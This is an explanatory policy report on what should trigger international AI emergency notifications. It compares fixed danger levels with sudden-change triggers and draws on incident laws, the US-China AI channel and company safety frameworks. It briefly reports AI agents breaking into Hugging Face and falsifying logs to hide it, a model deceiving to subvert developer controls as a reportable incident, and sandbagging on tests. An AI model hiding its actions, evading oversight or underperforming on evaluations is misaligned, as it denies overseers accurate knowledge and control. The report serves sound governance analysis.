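# Fixed danger levels or sudden changes: what should trigger an international AI emergency notification

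## What a notification trigger is, and what states have agreed so far

An international AI emergency notification is a warning that a state must send to another state or an international body within a set time of a dangerous development in AI. States have similar duties for other hazards. Under the International Health Regulations, for example, a government must tell the World Health Organization about certain outbreaks within 24 hours of assessing them. The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to open a channel for warnings about AI incidents, but neither government has published a rule for when it would have to use it.

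A notification trigger is the rule for when to send an emergency notification. A fixed-level trigger, often called an absolute threshold, fires when a measured capability reaches a level the parties chose beforehand. A relative trigger fires on a change in capability. It may be a step trigger, which fires when a new system exceeds an older one by a set amount, or a speed trigger, which fires when capability grows faster than a stated pace over a period. A combined trigger uses a fixed level with either a step or a speed trigger. The choice matters because capability can rise sharply without reaching a fixed level, and it can also rise a long way in steps too small to set off a step trigger.

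### The parts of a trigger

As a hypothetical example, two states could agree on a notification rule for AI models (the trained programs behind products such as chatbots). If a model scored 70 or more out of 100 on a joint test of hacking skill, the government of the country that built it would have to inform the other government within 72 hours and answer questions about who has access to the model.

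The quantity measured in this example is the test score, but it could also be the amount of computation used in training or the number of people hurt in an accident. The line is 70. Instead of a line, a relative trigger has a baseline, which is the level or pace from which the parties measure a change. A moving baseline shifts to each new model, whether or not anyone sent a notification about it, while an anchored baseline changes only when a notification or a full assessment resets it.

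The decision rule turns a measurement into a yes or a no. This is difficult because scores on AI tests are noisy and depend on how much effort the tester puts into getting the model's best performance. The rule has to specify, for example, whether a single run at 71 counts, or an average of 68 with a margin of error of four points. If the developer does the measuring, the rule also depends on the developer's honesty. Any rule has to trade off false alarms, where a notification goes out without a real danger, against misses, where a real danger leads to no notification. Requiring two separate tests to agree makes false alarms rarer and misses more common.

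The deadline needs a starting point as well as a length. A 72-hour deadline is much stricter if it starts at the test run than if it starts on the day the government learns the result, which could be weeks later when companies do the testing.

The last part is the duty that follows, which can be anything from sending a short message to halting training. This duty affects what states will accept in the other four parts. A government can accept a sensitive trigger if it only has to send a message, but if it would have to stop a training run, it will want a trigger that almost never fires and will have good reason to dispute every measurement.

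### One record, three triggers

An invented record of eight models, A to H, which appear over nearly six years, illustrates how the three capability triggers differ. The fixed-level trigger fires at a score of 70. The step trigger fires when a model beats the one before it by at least 15 points, so its baseline moves with each new model. The speed trigger fires when the best score has risen by at least 20 points in 12 months.

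| Model | Month | Score | Gain over previous model | Gain over past 12 months | Trigger that fires |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 20 | – | – | none |
| B | 12 | 22 | 2 | 2 | none |
| C | 18 | 38 | 16 | 18 | step |
| D | 33 | 45 | 7 | 7 | none |
| E | 36 | 52 | 7 | 14 | none |
| F | 39 | 59 | 7 | 21 | speed |
| G | 54 | 65 | 6 | 6 | none |
| H | 68 | 71 | 6 | 6 | fixed level |

With only the fixed-level trigger, no notification is required before month 68, not even for model C, the largest jump in the record. The step trigger fires for C and not again. The score climbs another 33 points from C to H, more than twice what the step trigger requires, but no single model adds more than seven. The speed trigger fires in the middle of that climb, when three models arrive within six months, but not during the slow last stretch, when the score crosses the danger line. Real records are less tidy,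 and a big enough jump will set off all three triggers.

### What capability triggers measure

The simplest quantity to measure is a benchmark score, the share of a fixed set of tasks, such as programming problems or biology questions, that a model gets right. Anyone with access to the model can repeat the test cheaply. But once models solve nearly every task, the score can barely rise, so a step or speed trigger that relies on it will stop firing however much the models improve.

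METR, a Californian non-profit that evaluates AI models, measures a time horizon instead. It times skilled people on a range of tasks and works out the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. A model with a one-hour horizon has even odds of completing a task that takes an expert an hour. Horizons have tended to multiply over time rather than grow by a constant number of minutes, so it makes more sense to express an increase as a ratio.

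The Epoch Capabilities Index comes from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends. Epoch combines results from many benchmarks into one score per model, using a statistical method that jointly estimates each benchmark's difficulty and each model's ability, so it can compare models that were never run on the same tests. A rise of ten points indicates general progress, but a government can't determine from it whether the model has become better at making pathogens or only at algebra.

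Effective compute is the computation used to train a model, adjusted for better algorithms. If a new method reaches the same result with half the computation, a training run that uses the method counts double. Effective compute is only a rough measure of how far a model has advanced, but it is attractive for early warning because developers can estimate it before the model is finished.

### Triggers that wait for harm

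All four of those quantities concern what a model could or might be able to do, whereas the incident-reporting laws passed so far mostly cover what a model has already done.

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to a person's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Providers of systems the Act classes as high-risk, such as those used in recruitment or policing, must report a serious incident to a national authority within 15 days of becoming aware of it. The limit is ten days for a death and two for disrupted infrastructure. Providers of general-purpose models that the Act classes as a systemic risk must report serious incidents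 to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. A voluntary code of practice for these providers also covers serious cybersecurity breaches, such as the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), with a five-day limit for reporting them.

California's SB 53, which the governor signed in September 2025, applies to developers of frontier models, meaning models trained with more than 10^26 computational operations. They have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and 24 hours to alert an appropriate authority if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The statute recognises four kinds of incident:

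- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their alteration or theft, if death or bodily injury results;
- loss of control of a model, if it causes death or bodily injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised, where catastrophic means more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident;
- a model's use of deception to subvert its developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

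Only the last of these can come before any harm is done. The third can apply when nobody is hurt, but then only after more than $1 billion in property damage. (The EU's fundamental-rights category needs no injury either, but it does need a breach that has already happened.)

There are decent reasons for laws to require reports after harm has occurred. An outsider can establish that a hospital lost power or that a patient died without first agreeing on a test for dangerous capability. The EU's reporting deadlines of 15, ten and two days also appear in its medical devices regulation, under which manufacturers report what a faulty product did to patients. After-the-fact reporting works tolerably for medical devices because finding a fault early can still protect most users, but it works badly if the first incident is itself the emergency.

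It can also leave out serious events that injure nobody. VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, describes two from 2026. During a safety exercise, nearly 700 agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) built with OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and tried to hide what they had done by falsifying logs. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. VOA mentions no injury in either case. If there was none, the first two categories of SB 53 would not apply, and the third would require enormous property damage. The fourth would depend on whether the falsified logs deceived the developer under the statute's definition, and on what the exercise was designed to provoke. Lawyers could still be disputing both points well after the 15-day reporting deadline.

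Both laws, moreover, oblige companies to inform regulators. Neither obliges a government to warn a foreign one.

### The US-China incident channel

The United States and China held their first intergovernmental dialogue on AI in Geneva in May 2024, and later that year Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed in Lima that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The Geneva dialogue did not continue after the change of administration in Washington, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*. In May 2026, after President Trump's state visit to China, Beijing confirmed that the two governments would hold a formal dialogue on AI governance, as the South China Morning Post (2026) reported.

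The idea of an incident line became public in September. The Chinese-language daily Sing Tao (星島日報) reported in *中美將於深圳重啟AI安全對話 商討風險管控與應急機制* (2026) that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had described plans for an emergency hotline and a common understanding of the main AI risks, including runaway agents. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) point out in *Before the first AI crisis* that US officials announced the line before the two presidents met. Trump had modest ambitions for the summit, and Khaleej Times reported in *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026) that he wrote beforehand that he wanted to leave the subject "exactly where it is".

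On 25 and 26 September, the US and Chinese governments each published one sentence on their agreement. In the White House version, the two countries "agreed to establish a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents", where SI stands for "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI. The Chinese version is almost identical but has "AI" for "SI"; ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints both. Neither sentence defines an incident. Two days later, the Greek technology site InfoCom noted in *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) that the governments had also not specified what information they would share or when the channel would start work.

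In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said each country would promptly notify the other of serious incidents involving its own models, according to Report's *США и Китай создают прямой канал связи по вопросам искусственного интеллекта* (2026), an Azerbaijani agency's account of the official text. This covers little of the five parts of a trigger. "Serious incidents" gives a rough idea of the quantity, but "promptly" sets no specific deadline, and there is no line or decision rule. On the duty that follows, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported on 17 November that officials had not said publicly what happens after an alert or who would staff the channel.

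The Shenzhen summit of 18 and 19 November does not seem to have filled the gaps. Xi told Trump that the two countries should strengthen communication and coordination to guard against AI safety risks, the Chinese state newspaper Global Times reported in *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The next day, Bessent singled out a different AI result, an understanding that no major military operation should start without human involvement, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. VOA later reported that no written statement from the talks included this understanding. The next session of the bilateral AI dialogue was due on 27 November, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場* from the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網. So no public list of triggers had emerged from the summit. A confidential one is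 possible, though officials did not hint at one in their remarks.

虎嗅网's *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026), a commentary on the Chinese business site Huxiu, attributes the gap to a disagreement over who decides that something is a serious threat to national security, and whether one side may set the notification threshold alone. It says Beijing insists on reciprocity. This is a commentator's interpretation, not a leaked negotiating text. The commentary also ties the channel to a near miss that CNN reported on 18 September. In the spring, US military analysts had used a chatbot to process intelligence on a Chinese cargo ship, and the resulting report wrongly said the ship was carrying nuclear components to Iran. A boarding operation was already under way when a senior analyst rejected the report. Neither government has linked the episode to the agreement. It is still a useful test case, because the danger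 came from a model's mistake and from people who believed it, so no capability trigger would have fired.

Outside experts expect the eventual list to consist of events. Paul Triolo of the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge told VOA that a likely trigger is an autonomous agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. That would cover intrusions like those at Hugging Face and the Australian portal, if one crossed between the two countries, and nobody would have to prove damage. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the two sides to concentrate on incidents that do grave physical or economic damage. One example would be a hospital that has to close because an AI system attacked its computers by accident. That would be a harm trigger much like the EU's. His Brookings colleague Melanie Sisson separates deliberate attacks using AI from accidents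 or unexpected behaviour during AI research. Her research category would allow the earliest notification, since researchers can see unexpected behaviour before anything has left the laboratory.

Others doubt that the governments have even agreed on what "incident" means. Stephen Wu, who runs an investment fund, asked in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* whether it means a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash. In the same article, the researcher Christopher LaRoche says that if AI agents got into sensitive infrastructure, it is unclear how either government would convince the other that no deliberate attack was under way. Any list of triggers would have to address this problem.

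None of these experts mentions a trigger based on capability itself, understandably, because reporting that a new model has passed a certain level, or has jumped well beyond its predecessor, reveals how far ahead the sender is. Reporting an escaped agent reveals an accident. Trump made the point about secrecy to reporters after the September summit: "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other" (quoted in CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). Triolo thinks the durability of even an incident channel will depend on how the two sides protect sensitive information.

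Triolo argues that each government first needs a domestic system that requires its major AI companies to report serious incidents, and that only then can the two governments agree on a threshold for notifying each other. A capability trigger would also need a shared way of measuring capability. The closest thing to a start on this is in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), where Bessent expects the two sides to exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before release. He did not mention scores or levels.

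## Triggers at a fixed danger level

The two governments have published no capability levels, but the companies that build the most advanced models have written their own. Most of them call these levels capability thresholds and use them to decide when a model needs stronger safeguards. Governments setting their own levels would face most of the same difficulties, so the companies' record since 2023 is the best available guide to how a fixed-level trigger works in practice.

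### From a threat scenario to a written threshold

A threshold starts from a threat scenario, which describes who might use a model to do harm, how they would do it, and what stops them now. In one scenario behind Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the voluntary safety policy of the company that makes the Claude models, a group with money and competent scientists wants a new biological or chemical weapon. The group would have to recruit one of the very few people in the world who know how to design one, but a capable enough model could provide that expertise instead.

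The written threshold follows this scenario closely. A model reaches the threshold when it can "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that is now the main barrier to novel weapons of this kind. Anthropic explains that, with the model's help, a well-resourced team could take a weapon from design through validation and formulation to dissemination, which would otherwise require a world-leading specialist. Footnotes define four of the terms.

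| Term in the threshold | Anthropic's definition |
|---|---|
| Catastrophic harm | Consequences comparable to or worse than those of COVID-19 |
| Well-resourced team | For example, one with millions of dollars and support from recent PhDs from top international programmes |
| Otherwise | For example, in a world with only the best AI models of 2023 |
| Small number of specialists | For example, hundreds |

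The 2023 date keeps the danger level fixed. Without it, evaluators would compare each model with the help people could already get from the previous one. A series of models could then make the specialist unnecessary through small improvements, without any single model reaching the danger level.

The footnotes give rough sizes for the team, the weapon and the pool of experts, but do not specify how well the model has to do the expert's job. Suppose a team would succeed one time in a thousand by itself, one time in twenty with the model and one time in four with the specialist. The wording does not settle whether the model has substituted for the specialist, so two honest evaluators could disagree.

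### Test, margin and declaration

Nobody can give a team the model to see whether the team produces a pandemic weapon, so developers test parts of the task instead, with questions about biology or with trials in which people do laboratory work with a model's help. When it rewrote its policy in February 2026, Anthropic (2026) said its models passed most of the tests it could run quickly. It could therefore no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results didn't show that the risk was high either. Anthropic also supported a long laboratory trial, but the evidence stayed ambiguous, especially because more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish.

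Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy names no test for the weapons threshold. Anthropic writes that it cannot yet specify in detail beforehand which evaluations will decide whether a model has crossed a threshold, and instead asks developers for "a strong argument" about risk. Its first policy, from September 2023, specified some tests in advance and called for a sixfold safety buffer in scale between the models under test and the threshold. Anthropic dropped both in October 2024. It argued that tests chosen in advance could miss new risks or turn out too strict, and that the science of evaluation was too immature to determine how large the buffer should be.

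The last step is to declare a crossing. Under version 3.4 of its policy, Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months that discusses whether the company believes it has crossed a threshold. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve the report. Between reports, Anthropic publishes a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed. A 30-day deadline applies to models used only inside the company, but it covers only risks from misaligned systems and from automated research. A model that crossed the novel weapons threshold inside the company would need no public analysis until its release, unless it also raised one of those two risks. This gap would matter in an international rule copied from the policy, because spies can steal an unreleased model.

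### How OpenAI and Google DeepMind draw their lines

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two danger levels. A model at the High level significantly increases the risk of severe harm through existing routes, and a model at the Critical level opens a new kind of route. Severe harm means thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. High models need safeguards before release, and Critical models need them during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release them. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) described the framework as still the foundation of its approach.

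In biology, a model is High if it gives novices "meaningful" help in creating known threats, compared with the tools of 2021. It is Critical if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, comparable to a novel agent in the top-risk class of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. It is also Critical if, when connected to laboratory equipment, it can complete the whole engineering or synthesis cycle of a regulated or novel threat without human intervention.

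OpenAI's thresholds don't match Anthropic's. A model that could make a known, regulated pathogen entirely by itself would be Critical at OpenAI. It wouldn't reach Anthropic's novel weapons threshold, because the pathogen isn't novel, although it might well reach a lower Anthropic threshold for helping people with basic technical training. The mismatch is larger for hacking. OpenAI has both a High and a Critical level for it, while Anthropic's version 3.4 has no threshold for cyberattacks. Its four thresholds cover chemical and biological weapons (two), misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and automated research. If a treaty only required each government to report the threshold crossings its companies declare, the same hacking ability would have to be reported at one American company but not at another.

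Google DeepMind uses critical capability levels, at which it considers a model to pose a heightened risk of severe harm. In September 2025 Google DeepMind (2025) announced that it had "sharpened" the definitions of these levels to identify the threats that need the strictest handling. In April 2026 version 3.1 of its framework added a new kind of level, the tracked capability level, in some domains. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, found that the September 2025 revision had made the definitions less precise. The earlier weapons level mentioned dual-use scientific protocols and self-replicating agents, while its replacement refers to "uplift in reference scenarios". The revision also merged two hacking levels with quantitative benchmarks into a single definition. Both descriptions of the revision could be accurate, since a company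 can narrow a level to the worst threats and still make it harder for outsiders to check, but for a notification rule the loss of checkability matters more.

Some companies also measure danger against what other models already offer. Stelling and colleagues point out that Meta's threshold applies only if a model would "uniquely enable" a threat scenario, and that Google DeepMind assesses its levels relative to widely available models. Such a threshold rises whenever a rival releases a more capable model, even though it looks fixed. Under Meta's wording, the second model able to carry out an attack might never meet the threshold.

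### Ruling a model out

Evaluators can also put the question the other way round, and ask whether they can show that a model is below the line. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), in force until February 2026, worked like this:

1. Anthropic compared each model with the last one it had fully assessed. A new full assessment was due if effective compute had grown at least fourfold, or if six months of improvements made after training had built up.
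2. In the full assessment it had to map the most likely threats, produce strong test evidence that the model lacked the necessary skills, and forecast how scores might rise before the next round. Testers had to work about as hard as a realistic attacker would, using versions of the model without its safety training.
3. If the evidence showed that the model was far enough below the threshold, existing safeguards stayed in place. If Anthropic could not show this, it had to act as though the model had crossed. It would then apply stricter safeguards and check the next threshold up.

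Anthropic also used a margin, though not a numerical one. A model had to be unlikely to reach the threshold even after outsiders improved it with widely accessible techniques. Anthropic expected that for a "substantial period" it might be unable to rule out a model reaching the threshold, even if the model was not demonstrably close to it. This is roughly what happened. Anthropic activated its stricter ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025. It later described models that had clearly approached its thresholds, but it could not tell whether they had passed them.

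In version 2.2, Anthropic promised to notify a relevant US government entity if a model required stronger protections than ASL-2, its basic level. A model required them if Anthropic could not rule out the need, so doubt alone could trigger the notice. The promise had no deadline, and the governance commitments in version 3.4 include no equivalent.

Rule-out is appealing as an international trigger because a developer gains nothing from careless testing: a poor test leaves the doubt in place. The obvious drawback is false alarms. A government that learns only that a developer can't show its model to be safe also has little justification for doing anything expensive, and Anthropic found that its own uncertainty made "a weak external case for taking multilateral action".

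Rule-out triggers can also become uninformative. Once models pass all the easy tests, no later model can be ruled out, so notifications become routine and give the recipient very little information. Anthropic met an early form of this problem with its threshold for fully automating an entry-level researcher's work. In February 2026, it determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but conceded that ruling this out with confidence was getting harder and took more subjective judgement than it liked (Anthropic, 2026). It had already committed to writing a sabotage risk report for every future frontier model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, whatever the threshold assessment concluded.

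### When the clock starts

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shows how much the choice of event that starts the deadline can matter. Under OpenAI's framework, a model is Critical for cybersecurity if it can, without human intervention, find and build working zero-day exploits (attacks on flaws unknown to the software's maker) of every severity in many hardened critical systems. A model is also Critical if it can devise and carry out novel attacks on hardened targets given only a high-level goal.

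On 7 August 2026, OpenAI reported in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it had concluded "last night" that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra. It based this on expert assessments and tests from the previous few days, and called the evaluations preliminary. On 1 September, OpenAI named Astra its first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity. The 72-hour deadline in the earlier hypothetical treaty could therefore fall on at least four different dates, depending on which event starts the clock.

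| Event that starts the clock | Date | Notification due |
|---|---|---|
| First test result that points to Critical | early August, exact day not public | three days later |
| OpenAI concludes that it cannot rule out Critical | 6 August | 9 August |
| OpenAI publishes that conclusion | 7 August | 10 August |
| OpenAI names Astra Critical | 1 September | 4 September |

Starting the notification period at the first test result would give the earliest warning, but evaluators often see odd results, and a rule that started the period at each one would discourage testing. A foreign government can easily verify the publication date, but the company chooses it. Waiting for the definite finding would have delayed the notice by 26 days, during which the model already existed. OpenAI's own framework treats a Critical model as dangerous before release.

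OpenAI did act on its doubts in August by pausing internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security controls, restricting the model's access to networks and tools, and setting up monitoring wherever Astra was acting as an agent. Its framework goes further at the Critical level and calls for halting further development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards. Perhaps OpenAI thought its doubts called for less action than a finding that Astra had reached that level, or perhaps it believed it had largely worked out the safeguards.

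The conclusion of 6 August looks like the best of the four starting points. Identifiable people made the decision, an inspector could later find it in the company's records, and it came before the long argument over whether the model was definitely Critical. But a company can put off the meeting, which a time limit on the assessment would help prevent. Under version 2.2 of its policy, Anthropic aimed to finish testing and reach a decision within about a month of a model becoming due for a full assessment. A treaty could treat missing such a deadline as a failure to rule out the Critical level.

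OpenAI published its conclusion within a day, so the Chinese government could read it at the same time as everyone else. A formal duty to notify would matter more with a developer that keeps such findings private. The duty would also need a second deadline for how soon a government must tell the other government after hearing from the company.

### What a fixed level does well

A fixed-level trigger applies however a model reached the danger level, so it catches a gradual increase like the one that ends with model H in the invented record. It also covers a company's first model, which has no predecessor to compare it with. A developer that reaches the level two years after everyone else is covered too, provided the threshold doesn't depend on what competitors offer.

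A government can also act more readily on a notice that a model has reached a fixed danger level. If it learns that a model can break into hardened systems unaided, it can focus on protecting its power grid and hospitals, whereas it would first have to interpret a notice that a model is 15 points better than the last one. Fixed levels also let people prepare before any model reaches them. OpenAI says that in June 2025, as its models neared the High level in biology, it set out plans for stronger safeguards, wider testing and work with outside experts.

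It is less clear whether a shared threshold produces shared judgement. Anthropic had hoped that its thresholds would do this, and that evidence that one had been crossed would persuade other companies and governments to act together. In its February 2026 review, the company concluded that this had mostly not happened, partly because the evidence was ambiguous. It also described a political climate in Washington that favoured competitiveness over safety. Two governments that had agreed on a threshold and a test would start from a better position than one company trying to convince everyone else, but they would still have to interpret the same kind of evidence.

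### Vague wording

The most systematic evidence on wording comes from Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, an organisation that assesses AI companies' risk management. They scored the safety frameworks of 12 companies on 65 weighted criteria. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. Eight companies scored 10% or less on quantified thresholds, and the typical threshold used a phrase such as "meaningful uplift" without specifying what counts as meaningful. Companies scored somewhat better on thresholds stated in words, but the highest score was 50%, shared by Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. All 12 scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate.

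These scores should be read with care. The criteria come from a risk management framework that Siméon Campos, who co-wrote the study, also helped write, and they borrow from industries such as aviation and nuclear power that have had decades to develop their numbers. The study grades companies' written commitments, and companies may do more or less than they have committed to. Its grade for Anthropic is based on the company's policy before the 2026 rewrite.

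A low score for numerical thresholds doesn't necessarily mean a company is acting in bad faith. A precise threshold on a poor test is of little use, and Anthropic gave up its fixed tests partly because its most accurate ones kept changing. But a company that interprets "meaningful" for itself only has to satisfy its own staff. A government would have to show that another government had failed to send a notification it owed, and it could almost never show that with wording this vague.

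### Stopping or testing just short

Any fixed threshold gives a developer a reason to stay under it. If the threshold is a score of 70, a company could stop training at 69, or it could train as planned and test half-heartedly so that the model scores below 70.

There is no clear public evidence that a developer has done either on purpose. Stopping short of a threshold can even be good practice inside a company. Under version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, if a model was "just barely below" a threshold, the Responsible Scaling Officer could restrict further training until stronger safeguards were ready. But if the notification trigger is fixed at 70, the other state would not be notified about a model at 69, which is almost as dangerous as one at 70.

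Weak testing is harder to detect. The closest evidence is Anthropic's October 2024 review of its first year under the policy. It found that some evaluations had left out basic techniques for getting a model's best performance, such as having it reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. One round of testing finished three days late, and the tests in one domain were not explicitly designed to establish the sixfold buffer. Anthropic judged the risk to be minimal, and the lapses seem like the mistakes of a busy team. But they became public because the company reported them, and a foreign government would have had little chance of finding them.

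The model may also score below its real ability, a behaviour known as sandbagging. OpenAI's framework lists this as an area for research and suggests either finding test methods that overcome it or assuming a conservative upper bound on what the model can do. Rule-out logic is similarly cautious because it counts doubt against the developer. It works less well when the developer judges its own evidence, as under version 2.2, where the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer made the final decision.

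### Thresholds that companies rewrite

Whoever sets a fixed danger level can later change it. Anthropic's policy has gone through nine versions since September 2023, five of them between February and July 2026. In March 2025 the company added a threshold called CBRN-4 for models that could substantially help the weapons programmes of moderately resourced states. In May 2025, the month it activated ASL-3, it excluded more kinds of insider from the thieves that the ASL-3 security standard had to stop. The February 2026 rewrite removed the promise to pause unilaterally, which, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, had been in the policy since the first version. Anthropic changed the threshold for automated research, which it defines partly by pace, in April and July 2026. It changed the novel weapons threshold in May of that year "to better track the threat model of concern".

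The effect is easiest to see by setting the 2025 and July 2026 wordings side by side. A model could reach CBRN-4 by designing new weapons, by substantially accelerating a state's existing work, or by dramatically lowering technical barriers, and the category included nuclear and radiological weapons. The threshold in version 3.4 covers chemical and biological weapons only. They must be novel and capable of harm on the scale of COVID-19, and the model must help all the way to dissemination. A model that greatly sped up a state's production of a known nerve agent could have crossed the 2025 line and would not cross the 2026 one. (It might reach Anthropic's lower weapons threshold, but only if it could also help people with basic technical training.)

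OpenAI's first framework had a Critical level for persuasion, for a model whose output could convince almost anyone to act on it. In April 2025, OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* moved persuasion out of the framework, so no model can now reach that level. OpenAI planned to handle persuasion through usage rules and investigations of misuse instead. It argued that persuasion did not fit its definition of severe harm, but thezvi's *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* called this argument "entirely unpersuasive".

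Companies sometimes rewrite their thresholds because they have learned more about the risks. Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, treated a model's ability to copy itself and survive without human help as grounds for stricter safeguards. By October 2024 the company had concluded that this ability, at the level it had first chosen, did not require them, and it turned the threshold into a checkpoint for further testing. A treaty that had locked in the 2023 version would have produced false alarms. Anthropic did not hide that it could make such changes. The Effective Altruism Forum post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* points out that the company had always kept the right to revise its policy, even if readers got the impression of a binding commitment. Stelling and colleagues credit Anthropic with explaining the 2026 rewrite at length, and note that when companies publish no reasons, outsiders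 can't easily tell whether they have adapted a policy or weakened it.

Governments could avoid part of this problem by setting the threshold themselves. If a treaty instead requires notification when a company declares that it has crossed its own threshold, the company can change the international trigger by editing a document on its website. Changing a jointly agreed threshold would require both governments' consent, which is slow, and the threshold would become outdated in the meantime. The parties could at least keep the old threshold in force until they agreed on a replacement, and require each government to report any change to a company threshold that affects the agreed one.

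## Sudden rises that a fixed level does not report

Even if governments keep firm control of an agreed danger level, a trigger tied to that level produces no notification until a model reaches it. A model could improve enormously in one step and still fall below the level. Whether the other government needs to know about such a jump depends mostly on how long that government would take to prepare.

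### How a jump shortens the time left

A rough estimate of the time before a model reaches the danger level is:

time left = (line − level) / pace

Suppose the danger level is a score of 100, the best model scores 40, and the best score rises by 10 points a year. At that pace, models will reach the danger level in six years. If a new model then scores 55, 4.5 years remain at the old pace. If progress has also become three times as fast, only 1.5 years remain.

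In the worse case the government has lost 4.5 years. The jump accounts for only 1.5 of them, and the other three come from the change of pace, which nobody can determine from a single new score. If hospitals and power companies need two years to secure their systems, they have plenty of time at the old pace but would finish six months too late at the new one. A fixed-level trigger alone would produce a notification only when no time was left.

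The formula assumes that capability grows by a steady number of points. For a quantity that tends to multiply, such as METR's time horizon, counting doublings makes more sense. Going from one-hour tasks to a danger level set at 16 hours takes four doublings, or 32 months if each takes eight months. After a jump to four hours, two doublings remain, which would take 16 months at the old rate, or eight months if the doubling time has halved. Neither method can reliably predict when the level will be reached, because the pace is estimated from a handful of models. But a government can see without an exact date that a two-year plan no longer fits in the time remaining.

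A jump may also come from a new method that other developers could copy or discover themselves, so the time left may be shrinking in laboratories that neither government is watching. If nobody expected the jump, the forecast behind a government's defence plans was wrong, and the government has reason to recheck the other dates in those plans.

### Cyber capability in spring 2026

Hacking is the clearest recent case. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, built The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network. AISI estimates that the attack would take a person about 20 hours. The attacker has to explore the network, steal credentials, move between machines and extract data from a protected internal database (*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, 2026).

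In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had decided not to release to the public. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model completed an average of 22 steps and finished the whole attack in three of ten attempts. The next best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps, and no model had finished the attack before. The average rose by only six steps, but complete attacks, which matter more to an attacker who wants the database, went from none to three in ten.

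AISI ran more tests in May and published the results in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* It tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and a newer checkpoint (a later saved version) of Mythos Preview. It also added a second range, Cooling Tower, which simulates an attack on industrial equipment. The last column of the table applies a hypothetical fixed level of five complete attacks in ten attempts on The Last Ones.

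| Model | The Last Ones completed | Cooling Tower completed | Hypothetical level reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | none | none | no |
| Mythos Preview, April | 3 of 10 | none | no |
| GPT-5.5, May | 3 of 10 | none reported | no |
| Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint, May | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 | yes |

Under that rule, the April result would not have required a notification, although it was the first sign that a model could carry out the whole attack. A model crossed the fixed level about a month later, without a new product launch. A government that waited for the crossing would have lost that month, and a rule that covered only newly launched models might not have applied.

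These ranges are easier than real targets. They have no active defenders and do not penalize a model for setting off security alerts, so AISI could not say whether Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended system. Anthropic's tests on real software support the range results, however. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the model found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. These are a developer's claims about its own product, but Anthropic also said that the maintainers had patched the flaws it described in detail.

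### A rise that met no line

Anthropic withheld the model because it was too good at hacking. Its main safety policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy, had no threshold for hacking, either in the version in force that April or in the later version 3.4. In the system card, its published report on the model's tests and risks, Anthropic concluded that catastrophic risks remained low. It added in a footnote that the decision to withhold the model did not stem from the policy.

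Anthropic had deliberately set no threshold for cyber operations, because it wasn't clear where one should go and because cyber skills might also help defenders. Version 2.2 of its policy, from May 2025, instead put cyber operations on a separate list of capabilities that needed ongoing assessment. The description mentioned discovering chains of zero-day exploits, and Anthropic said it would consider limiting access to models with advanced skills of this kind.

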